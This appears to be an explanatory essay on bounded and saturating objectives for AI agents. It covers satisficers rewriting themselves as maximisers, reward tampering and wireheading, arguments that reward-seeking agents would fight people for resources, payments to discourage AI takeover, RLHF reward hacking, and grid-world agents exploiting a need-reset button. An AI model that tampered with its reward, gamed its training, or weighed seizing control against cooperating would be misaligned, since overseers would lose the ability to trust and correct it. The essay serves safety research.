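With a penalty of 0.001 per unit, each attempt carries a penalty of 0.0015 and the formula gives 2.78, so the planner stops after three. A fourth attempt would add only 0.0009, which is less than its penalty. Cutting the penalty to a billionth per unit raises the number of attempts only to nine. The planner would make all 666 attempts only if the penalty were below about 6 × 10⁻⁶⁶⁶ per unit. The result is more sensitive to how reliable each attempt is. If each works only 1% of the time, a planner with a penalty of 0.001 per unit makes 189 attempts and uses 283.5 units.

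A penalty of 0.001 per unit doesn't help the rich experiences. They use the whole budget, so it subtracts 1, their entire score, while three attempts at the stimulus leave a net score of 0.9945. Without a penalty, the choice depends on reliability. Rich experiences that are certain to work beat even 666 attempts at the stimulus. But if each has a 99.9% chance of working, 50 of them give an expected score of 0.999 and leave no budget for back-ups. Three attempts at the stimulus match that score, and four exceed it.

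Assuming that failures are independent is optimistic for an untested stimulus. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stimulus feels like nothing, so that every attempt fails. Repetition then cannot raise the chance of success above 90%. If the rich experiences are still 99.9% reliable and fractions of a copy are possible, the planner does best to make two attempts and use the other 997 units for rich experiences. Here, seeking certainty leads the planner to keep the rich experiences, which maximizing the plain sum would have eliminated, but only while it remains uncertain whether the stimulus works.

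### A cap, a threshold and a limit that is never reached

The calculation above applies to an agent that maximises the expected value of a capped quantity. A satisficer instead accepts any option whose expected uncapped value reaches some threshold. A saturating objective never reaches its limit, so an agent with one always gains from having more.

A comment under Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives an example of how much the difference can matter. The agents make paperclips, a standard stand-in for an arbitrary goal, and the cap or threshold is 9.

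| Option | Capped maximiser: E[min(x, 9)] | Satisficer: is E[x] at least 9? | Saturating maximiser: E[x/(x + 1)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 20 paperclips for certain | 9 | Yes | 0.95 |
| 90% chance of 10 paperclips | 8.1 | Yes | 0.82 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | Yes | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The last gamble has an expected value of ten paperclips, so the satisficer may accept it despite almost certainly ending up with none. The two maximisers treat the gamble as practically worthless.

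The satisficer does avoid endless effort to become more certain. Armstrong's version meets its goal once it is 90% sure it has built ten paperclips, so it has no need to keep counting them. But its rule doesn't determine which acceptable option it chooses. When a commenter asked about a choice between 20 certain paperclips and a 90% chance of an astronomical number, Armstrong replied that the satisficer would be indifferent and need a tie-breaker. He also considered requiring that its expected total never fall below the threshold later. The satisficer could meet that requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, since no new information could then lower its estimate.

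With a saturating objective, the planner gains from both more certainty and more quantity, so a penalty on spending has to limit both. Suppose the stimulus is certain to work and the planner scores the total T as T/(T + 1,000). Spending s units on the stimulus gives a score of s/(s + 1), and with a penalty of 0.001 per unit, the best s is about 30.6. Under the same conditions, a planner with a hard cap stops at 1.5 units. Without a penalty, the saturating planner spends all 1,000 units.

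### Why a bounded agent might still seek control

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the insurance argument to an agent that can enlarge its own budget. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping, because it might have miscounted, hallucinated the paperclips, or falsely remembered making them. Bostrom calls cases like this "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most available resources into equipment for its goal, harming people in the process.

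The argument assumes that the agent's doubt never reaches zero and that more equipment always reduces it. It also assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get resources, has no other goal that needs them, and doesn't endanger the paperclips by seizing them. The last assumption may be false while people can still fight back, because the agent could be far more likely to lose that fight than to find an error on the thousandth recount. But the danger deters the agent only if losing would set back its goal. If people switched it off, an agent that has to make ten paperclips every year would lose all future batches, while one that had to make only ten in total would leave its finished paperclips intact.

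Armstrong argues that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected value, while a satisficer sometimes takes another one, so a satisficer can get at least as high an expected total by replacing itself with a maximiser. If it can rewrite its own code, replacing itself may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan. Armstrong assumes that such rewriting is simple, that nothing in the program reliably forbids it, and that other agents don't penalise maximisers just for being maximisers.

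A commenter gives the example of Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips who appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10 and expect 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser to meet her threshold. If she could commit to a strategy in advance, she would not need the rewrite, but she would still act like a maximiser. If her goal were instead to maximise the expected value of min(x, 9), accepting the 9 and waiting for the 10 would both be worth 8.5, so she would have no reason to rewrite herself.

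The title of Armstrong's post, "Satisficers want to become maximisers", is too strong for a satisficer that already meets its threshold. Becoming a maximiser is then one acceptable action among many. The agent's objective gives it no particular reason to choose or avoid that action, so it could still become one. Another commenter adds that the satisficer might build a maximising helper that keeps gathering resources after the threshold is met.

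A bounded agent can also reach its maximum without doing its task. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a more intelligent one finds that it can modify its sensor to report 1 whatever happens on the board. Raising a reward by acting on the signal or its inputs, instead of doing what the reward was meant to track, is called reward tampering or wireheading.

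In their model, a judge issues a reward based on the state of the world, but the agent sees only what its sensor reports, and its actions can change how the sensor works. Suppose the program wins 90% of its games, so honest play has an expected reward of 0.8. If tampering works 99% of the time and otherwise leads to a loss, its expected reward is 0.98, so the program tampers. This requires an agent that maximises the reward it observes, has some way to change the sensor, and can predict what the change will do. The cap on reward limits the incentive to tamper but doesn't remove it. A program that already wins 99.9% of its games has an expected reward of 0.998, so it would gain from tampering only if tampering worked more than 99.9% of the time.

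Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to change what the agent values. Their agent treats rewards as evidence about which states of the world are good. It may take an action only if, in every state that could result, it assigns the same probabilities to its sensor's rewards as to an honest judge's. Rigging the sensor fails this test because the sensor would then report a win even in states that the agent doesn't believe are wins. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent limited to actions that pass has no incentive to tamper, though how to specify suitable prior beliefs robustly remains an open problem. In their comparison with Nozick's experience machine, an agent that maximises its reward signal would plug in, while one that values states of the world would refuse. But the remedy doesn't limit how much effort the agent puts into winning, so an agent that cares about the real board can still take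 extra precautions against losing.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that tampering leads to a struggle for control. In a summary for the news site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward. Its experience so far is equally consistent with the reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by putting paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so the agent then tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

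An agent needs very few resources to put up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it, but the danger comes from keeping the paper in place. Cohen and Hutter point out that more energy could always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, and conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

Their argument applies to agents that plan over the long term in an unfamiliar environment. The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can, without a strong built-in bias toward any one of them. It must also be willing to test these hypotheses when doing so risks little reward, able to intervene in its own feedback, and capable of gaining enough power to beat people in a direct contest. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen breaks the paper's argument into six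 assumptions and estimates how likely each is to fail. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 39% or more, but that figure also depends on guesses about laws, enforcement and how careful developers are.

Critics of the first assumption argue that an agent trained with rewards may never try to maximise reward, just as most people don't devote themselves to maximising dopamine. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must work out what produces reward in each game and then pursue that. The example is good evidence that a capable learner will sometimes reason about the source of its reward. It is less clear whether the learner would do so everywhere, though Cohen thinks it would discover that the strategy works elsewhere too.

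The limit in the camera example applies to each reading, so the total can keep growing for as long as the camera survives, just as it could with a cap on each experience. If the camera has a 1% chance of breaking each year, it will last about 100 years on average. Halving that risk doubles the expected total, and halving it again has the same effect. Discounting future rewards bounds the total, which limits how much protecting the camera can add. Suppose each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, on a scale where an endless run of 1s is worth 1. A camera with a 1% yearly risk is then worth about 0.917, so even perfect protection can add no more than 0.083. An agent that doesn't discount would therefore defend its camera much harder.

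Bounding the reward does very little to make an agent cautious. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, note that reinforcement learning researchers almost always assume bounded rewards. They make an agent cautious by adding pessimism. The agent considers enough of its most probable models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. It also sometimes lets a mentor act for it. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause certain kinds of unprecedented event, even if its designers didn't know how to describe them. In its general form, though, the method is computationally intractable.

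### What would make it stop?

Penalizing resource use is the simplest answer to the insurance problem, and in one experiment with learning agents it restored the intended task. The penalty has to apply however the agent gets the resources. An agent penalized for electricity it buys but not for electricity it steals has a reason to steal, and a capable agent might tamper with the meter. Even a tiny penalty can work, as the nine attempts at a billionth per unit showed.

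A designer could instead specify what probability of success is enough. With a threshold of 99.9%, the planner in the example would again stop after three attempts. Unlike the paperclip satisficer, it would reject the long shot, because its threshold applies to the chance of success. But all plans that reach 99.9% would rank equally, including drastic ones, so the planner would still need a rule in favour of modest plans. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests combining a band of acceptable certainty with limits on computing, energy and the area in which the agent may act, but notes that Bostrom considered similar proposals and thought constraining the AI would still be extremely difficult.

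Deadlines remove a different part of the incentive, the reason to keep checking after the task is due. An agent that has to make a million paperclips by midnight gains nothing from counting them the next morning, though it may still put a great deal of effort into making sure of success before midnight. Telling the agent to finish "as soon as possible" is less effective, because it may keep checking that it really has finished.

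Competing goals can limit repeated attempts in the same way as a penalty on resource use. Suppose the planner also values artworks, and each unit of resources spent on them adds 0.001 to the score without limit. A fourth attempt at the stimulus would add less than the 0.0015 that the same resources would add through art, so the planner stops after three and gives the other 995.5 units to artists. If the other goals are capped too, the planner still uses spare resources to make reaching the caps more certain, but has to spread them across more goals. With 100 such goals, each needing the same kind of 1.5-unit attempt, the budget covers six or seven attempts at each, and a larger budget would cover more. An unlimited goal provides another use for the spare resources, but it can have its own intense state that takes few resources to produce. A penalty on resource use avoids this because it rewards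 leaving resources unused.

### Agents that settle for little

Some recent proposals try to use the bound to make cooperation more attractive than seizing control. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, recommends training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value. The ideal is a saturating curve,

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. With this curve, the AI's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich it is. Extra wealth shrinks the difference between any two options by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

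Suppose an AI whose goals differ from its developers' thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning nearly unlimited resources and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. Now suppose α is 0.01 and the AI gives people a 51% chance of honouring an offer of x dollars. It cooperates if

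0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which means that x must be greater than 100 × ln 51, or about 393. Forethought gives the figure as $394, equivalent to about 10¢ a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. With an α 10,000 times smaller, the offer rises to about $3.94 million.

An AI can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. If its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, the expected utility is about 0.50 for cooperating and 0.09 for stealing, so it cooperates. If α is 0.1, the expected utility is 0.51 for cooperating and 0.63 for stealing, so it steals.

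No payment works if the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and aim the proposal mainly at earlier, less powerful AIs, which could reveal their misalignment and help with safety research before stronger ones are built.

Developers would also have to instil the preference without offering real opportunities to take over the world, so they would rely on behaviour learned in safer settings to carry over. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes training with twelve versions of a written risk-averse character, alongside three controls. As a side effect, the training strengthened the preference for immediate reward. The paper advises against using risk-aversion training as a safety layer until researchers understand such side effects. This one is a serious concern for the proposal because it could give an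 AI new reasons to tamper.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI most of what it wants when that takes few resources. For example, an AI that wants a high score could get one at the end of every task, as long as developers didn't catch it undermining their control. Developers would look for a reward that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of its favorite outcome among those that take few resources. If the AI thinks they are 95% likely to deliver the reward, it would value cooperation about as much as a 94% chance of that outcome. An AI with no larger ambitions would then attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 94%.

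The essay compares this to feeding a dog. A hungry dog works hard for a trainer who controls all the food, but it is less reliable out of sight or near spilled food. Redwood Research thinks much of the safety research people want from AIs is like the dog's work out of sight, because people can't easily check it. But a well-fed AI may try less hard, so the proposal adds a small bonus for good performance.

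Satisfying an AI's modest wants could leave it driven mostly by more ambitious ones. If 90% of its unwanted motivation is easy to satisfy and the rest is a desire for power, satisfying the 90% leaves mostly the desire for power, though the AI would still be more afraid of getting caught than a purely power-seeking one. Developers must also find out what the AI wants. In two trials of the procedure, Claude 4.6 Opus mostly denied having such preferences. In one it reluctantly chose a charitable donation, and in the other it refused both options. A related proposal, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, would give the AI a relatively safe motivation in advance, so that if training accidentally rewards cheating, it strengthens that motivation instead of a more dangerous one. Developers could then satisfy the safer motivation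 when they use the AI.

Quantilizers, another design, choose at random among the better actions a trusted source might take, instead of always choosing the best. In a reply on Forethought's newsletter, a defender of risk aversion says that training a quantilizer is still an open problem. Unlike quantilizing, risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility.

### When control is the surer route

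Whether a cap only turns effort toward reaching it with certainty depends on how likely an attempt to seize control is to succeed. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of reaching its cap by ordinary means and would lose everything if it tried to seize control and failed. It would try only if it thought its chance of success was above 99%. Without the cap, if control would bring 1,000 times as much reward, it would try at any chance above about 0.1%. The cap therefore stops the agent from trying over most of the range of possible chances. The caution that makes an agent near its cap refuse reasonable gambles is an advantage here.

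The result weakens if the agent loses little when an attempt fails. Thornley expects risk-averse AIs to have a very strong incentive to "bank" their goals, which means securing some achievement that later events can't undo. An AI that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 might launch some into space. Banking makes such an AI less desperate, because it gets something even if people shut it down, but it also leaves less for people to threaten to take away. Regular payments are a better deterrent because the AI loses future payments if it rebels.

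The complaint is right above the 99% threshold, where the capped agent seizes control too. More capable agents are more likely to be above that threshold. They may also get better at their ordinary tasks, but if people can withhold the reward, an agent can't be more confident of getting it by ordinary means than it is that people won't withhold it. That limit doesn't apply to its confidence in getting the reward by force.

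## What happens when learning agents are trained on clipped or bounded rewards?

Researchers have trained learning agents on clipped and bounded rewards for more than a decade, in experiments with video games, small simulated worlds and language models. They treat the rewards as scores and do not assume that the agents feel anything. The experiments show what an agent does when a limit applies to each reward, to each completed task, or to the total reward it can collect. Theoretical arguments about bounded agents mostly concern agents that find the best available plan, but a real learner has to discover a good plan by trial and error, and a limit on reward can make that easier or harder.

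### Clipped scores in Atari games

The best-known case is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues described in 2015. It learned to play many Atari 2600 games with the same settings, although the games' scoring scales differ widely. In Pong no reward is larger than 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points. Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards, treating every reward above 1 as 1 and every reward below −1 as −1. They did this to make learning manageable across games, not to restrain the agent.

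Most rewards in these games are larger than 1, so a clipped agent in effect counts its rewards instead of adding them up. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) raise this objection in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. A clipped Ms. Pac-Man agent gets 1 for a 25-point pellet and 1 for a ghost worth 64 times as much, so it should prefer two pellets to one ghost. Clipping is close to the flattest rule for single experiences, which scores every good experience as 1, and it likewise favours number over intensity.

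Van Hasselt and colleagues removed clipping from an improved version of DQN to see how it had affected behaviour. Without clipping, the size of the learning steps varies more than a millionfold between games, which makes learning very difficult, so they added a method called Pop-Art. It keeps a running estimate of the average and spread of the values the network has to predict, and rescales those values to a standard range. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same. Unlike clipping, this rescaling keeps a ghost worth 64 times as much as a pellet.

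Both kinds of agent trained on 57 games for 200 million frames each. The best agent in each game was then scored over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes.

| Game | Random play | Clipped agent | Unclipped agent with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
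| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |

In the two games whose play van Hasselt and colleagues describe, clipping favoured frequent small rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on clipped rewards went after ghosts no more than pellets, while the unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored 83% more. In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent quickly shot the mothership, which brings many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but it earned more points over a whole game. This is partly because both agents discount the future so steeply that they consider only about the next dozen seconds, and clipping happened to steer the agent toward a safer strategy.

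The other scores are harder to interpret. At Star Gunner the unclipped agent did worse than random play, so it had failed to learn the game, and its low score is little evidence of which rewards the clip favours. Over all 57 games the two agents performed roughly equally. The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of them, with a median gain of 0.4% and a mean gain of 34%.

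*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) gives clearer evidence that clipping mainly helped with learning. A single agent had to learn all 57 games. A standard agent's median score was about 60% of human level with clipped rewards and close to zero without clipping. With Pop-Art added, the median was 110% with clipping and 101% without. Unclipped games with huge scores probably dominated the changes to the shared network, much as an intense state takes up all of a planner's resources. If so, Pop-Art solved the problem by putting the games on comparable scales, without giving a ghost and a pellet the same reward.

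### Flattened scores in language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Very high scores are suspect because the language model may have found a flaw in the reward model instead of a better answer. One model in the experiments below was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. It wrote at length about beaches and snorkelling but never compared the prices.

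Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have a limit, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method starts with the reward model's score r for a response and subtracts its score r₀ for a reference response from the model they started with. It then applies an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

reward = 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r₀))).

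A response that matches the reference gets 0.5. One that scores a point higher gets 0.73, and leads of three and five points get 0.95 and 0.993. Under the reward model's own formula, each number is the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. Fu and colleagues compared these probabilities with another model's judgements and found that they matched those judgements well up to about 0.8 but poorly above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points, so gains beyond that are weak evidence of better quality.

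In their first experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on about 33,000 examples. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared the model's responses from before and after this training. A model that had not improved would win half the time. The table gives win rates adjusted for length, since judges tend to favour long responses.

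| Reward used in training | Limit on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by running mean and spread | None | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | Moves with the mean | 0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Upper limit only | 48% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 67% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the reference | 0 to 1 | 71% |

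Clipping limits every reward, but the limits move with the running mean of the model's scores. As the scores rise, so does the ceiling, and a response that once reached it may later fall below it. This is probably why the clip did not help, while a fixed ceiling of 5 points on the raw score did reduce reward hacking.

The sigmoid does not change which of two responses scores higher against the same reference, so a response that exploits errors in the reward model still ranks above one that doesn't. But the sigmoid reduces how much the trained model gains by producing that response. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which works like the planner's resource penalty. Moving from a five-point lead to a ten-point lead adds 5 to the raw reward but only about 0.007 to the sigmoid, so even a small penalty can outweigh it. When Fu and colleagues left the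 reward uncapped and made this penalty ten times as large, the win rate also improved.

A limit on each item also works better for the language model than it did for the planner. The planner could respond to a cap on each experience by making more copies of it, but the language model gives only one response to each prompt in training, so a cap on the reward for a response limits the total reward the model can get from that prompt.

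Fu and colleagues also attribute the success to more stable learning. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, and the language model then learns from bad estimates. They prove that bounded rewards keep the variance of the total discounted reward below 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied at each step. But they set γ to 0.999, which makes this limit one million, so the proof guarantees very little. The training curves are better evidence, since the critic's errors were smaller and steadier with the sigmoid.

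In the second set of experiments, which used four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, the benefit depended on the model and the algorithm. With PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero on the raw score, but its training stayed stable with the sigmoid. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed on the raw score but kept a win rate above 60% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward.

The sigmoid helped less with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO generates several responses to a prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's spread. Llama's win rate fell from 68% to 52% with the raw score and to about 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen ended slightly higher with the raw score (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%).

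This fits the explanation based on the critic, but dividing rewards by their spread may also matter, because it can undo much of the flattening. If a group had just two responses, with rewards of 0.98 and 0.99, GRPO would turn them into about −1 and +1, just as it would with rewards of 0 and 1. A training method that keeps rescaling rewards can therefore give a tiny difference near the limit as much weight as a large one.

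Other results in the study weaken the case for the sigmoid. In the first experiment, averaging five reward models without capping anything reached a win rate of 61%, so improving the reward estimate can partly substitute for flattening it. In the second, direct preference optimisation, which learns from the human comparisons without a reward model, often did as well as the sigmoid or better. The sigmoid also did little to raise the best win rate a model reached during training. Its main advantage was that the model stayed good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training before it got worse. Other language models did most of the judging, but when two of the researchers rated 200 examples from one setting, they found win rates of 70% and 71.5%, close to the automated judge's 68.5%. All the training used dialogue, and it is still unknown whether the benefits extend to reasoning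 tasks.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly describes rewards with diminishing returns as one defence, but warns that they fail under excessively aggressive optimisation. It recommends combining them with limits on how far the model may drift.

Saturation can also hinder learning, a problem that *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines for GRPO. When every response to a prompt gets the same high reward, none is above or below average, and the model learns almost nothing from that prompt. In that work the ties arise because the model already does well, but a hard cap would create them among all responses above the limit. Changing the statistics of the rewards did not reliably solve the problem. Adding plausible wrong answers to the group worked best, because the good ones then scored above average again. This improved average performance in two Qwen3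 models and carried over to a Llama model. However, the method requires knowing which answers are wrong, and a capped score no longer shows this among responses at the limit.

### Rewards that satisfy a need

A clip or a sigmoid limits the reward for one thing, while a homeostatic reward is modelled on how an animal becomes sated with food. The designer gives the agent one or more needs, each with a set point where the need is satisfied. The agent's drive measures how far its needs are from their set points, and its reward is the reduction in drive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the central result, that maximising this reward is mathematically equivalent to staying as close as possible to the set points.

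Suppose hunger is 1 and the drive is hunger squared. A meal that reduces hunger to 0.5 lowers the drive from 1 to 0.25, so the reward is 0.75. A second identical meal brings hunger to zero, and the reward is only 0.25. A third overshoots to −0.5, which raises the drive back to 0.25, so the reward is −0.25. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) derives in general that an agent is punished if it keeps consuming beyond its set point, and that the punishment is larger the further beyond it the agent already was.

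An agent with a homeostatic objective has no reason to stockpile whatever satisfies it most easily, so researchers have proposed such objectives as a safer target. But this protection depends on the agent's record of its needs accurately reflecting what it has done. Rats with electrodes could apparently avoid satiation by triggering the reward directly, and an artificial agent might do the same if it can change that record.

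Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares and has seven possible actions. It gets a task reward of up to 1 for finishing, with a deduction for time, and nothing if it doesn't finish.

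Metoyer added three needs, for seeing new views, for grasping and for opening doors. Each starts an episode at 0.5 and grows slightly with every step, up to a maximum of 1. New views reduce the first need a little, while picking up an object or opening the door reduces the relevant need by up to 1. No need can fall below zero, so this version has no penalty for overshooting. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and it starts at

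3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

No policy can earn more than this from its needs. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on to D_T at the end. The rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Every intermediate drive value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Since the final drive cannot be negative, the total reward is at most 0.75. An agent that lets a need grow and then relieves it only regains the reward it lost while the need was growing. The limit still holds with discounting, because the relief comes after the loss and so counts for less. This caps the total reward for a whole episode, which is much stricter than clipping each reward, as in the Atari games.

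### An action that resets the needs

In the main experiment, Metoyer gave some agents a button that set all three needs to zero. For the other agents, the button did nothing. Pressing the working button on the first step gave the full reward of 0.75 at once, and later presses gave reward only for whatever need had grown back since. The agents learned with PPO for two million steps, and a run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its episodes near the end of training.

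| Task | Growth of needs per step | Advantage normalisation | Solved with reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

An advantage is an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. Normalisation rescales these estimates within each small batch to a standard spread. In DoorKey, agents solved 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it.

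The trained DoorKey agents that had a reset action collected 93 to 96% of the bounded reward when Metoyer replayed them on 200 layouts. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and a typical episode lasted almost until the time limit.

Needs helped agents learn the task unless the agents could reset them. In DoorKey with normalisation on, agents with only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to 20, but adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1. The improvement probably came from rewarding the steps on the way to the goal, since agents whose needs never grew back learned the task about as fast as those whose needs did.

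Charging for the reset action restored the task. The table shows the results for DoorKey with slowly growing needs and normalisation on.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

A rough calculation suggests why the change came between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1. An agent that presses on 6.1% of its steps presses about once every 16 steps. In that time each need grows by 16/160, or 0.1, so a press earns about 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 if nothing else has relieved the needs. A penalty of 0.01 removes a third of this reward, while a penalty of 0.1 exceeds it, so pressing that often results in a net loss. At 0.1, many more runs succeeded than the 3 of 20 Metoyer had predicted, but agents still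 learned more slowly than those without the action. He tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exact turning point is unknown.

### Why this was a failure of learning

Agents that ignored the task for relief earned less reward than they could have. The best policy is to tamper briefly and then go to the goal. Metoyer searched for solutions on 200 layouts of each task and found that pressing once or twice and then solving the task earned at least 1.46 on every layout, after discounting. An episode in which the agent fails the task can earn at most 0.75, because it gets no task reward. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7.

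When needs grew slowly on a simplified grid, where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, pressing the button was worth only 0.012 more than never pressing it. In that case, the best policy was never to press once the penalty for pressing exceeded about 0.011. The learner's trouble therefore began with an incentive that would make little difference to an ideal agent.

The agents chose among their seven actions almost at random, so they hadn't become skilled at pressing the button either. A random agent would press it on 14.3% of its steps, and in DoorKey with slowly growing needs, the trained agents pressed it less often than that.

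Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already collects most of the bounded reward. A random agent in DoorKey would press about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs close to zero. It would rarely reach the goal, and the occasional reward for doing so has to compete with frequent small rewards for relief. Nearly all the DoorKey agents reached the goal early in training, half of them within about 27,000 steps, but few got any better at it. Of the 77 runs that found the goal and later failed, only 7 had learned to reach it with any regularity before getting worse. Metoyer did not test this explanation directly, and it may be wrong in its details.

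An easy source of reward can also distract a learner when the reward has no cap. Metoyer cites an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which agents earned reward for seeing things they could not predict, and could change the channel on a noisy television. The television drastically slowed their learning, though some agents still found the task.

The study is a single-author preprint that used two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, PPO. PPO's bonus for varied behaviour especially needs further testing, because the failed agents behaved almost at random. The event detector also missed every door opening in the first episode of each training environment. Metoyer wrote down most of his predictions before training and reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed, so selective reporting is less of a worry, although nobody else can confirm when he wrote the predictions.

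He also calculated the best policies for an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it. This difference is largely not a concern, because the agents trained without the reset action had the same narrow view and usually solved the task. An agent with the reset action could have done the same by never using it.

### What the bound did prevent

The same study also has evidence for bounded rewards. Even without a reset button, an agent can exploit its needs by dropping the key and picking it up again, since each pick-up relieves the need to grasp. Metoyer calls this farming. He compared the bounded reward with a bonus that gave a fixed amount for every such event, however often it was repeated.

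With advantage normalisation off, agents farmed the unlimited bonus in all 20 runs. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and collected a total bonus of 77, far more than the reward available from the task. Under the same conditions, agents with the bounded reward never farmed it and solved the task in all 40 runs, 20 with slowly growing needs and 20 with faster-growing ones. The cap works as intended here because repeating a loop of actions gives the agent no net reward once the growth of its needs is subtracted.

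Normalisation weakened that protection in DoorKey. With it on, no agent farmed the bounded reward when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. When needs grew faster still, farming was bad by the agents' own objective. The farmers lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode on their needs because they kept relieving the need to grasp while the other two stayed near their maximum. In KeyCorridor, some agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all stopped, and every run without the reset action solved the task.

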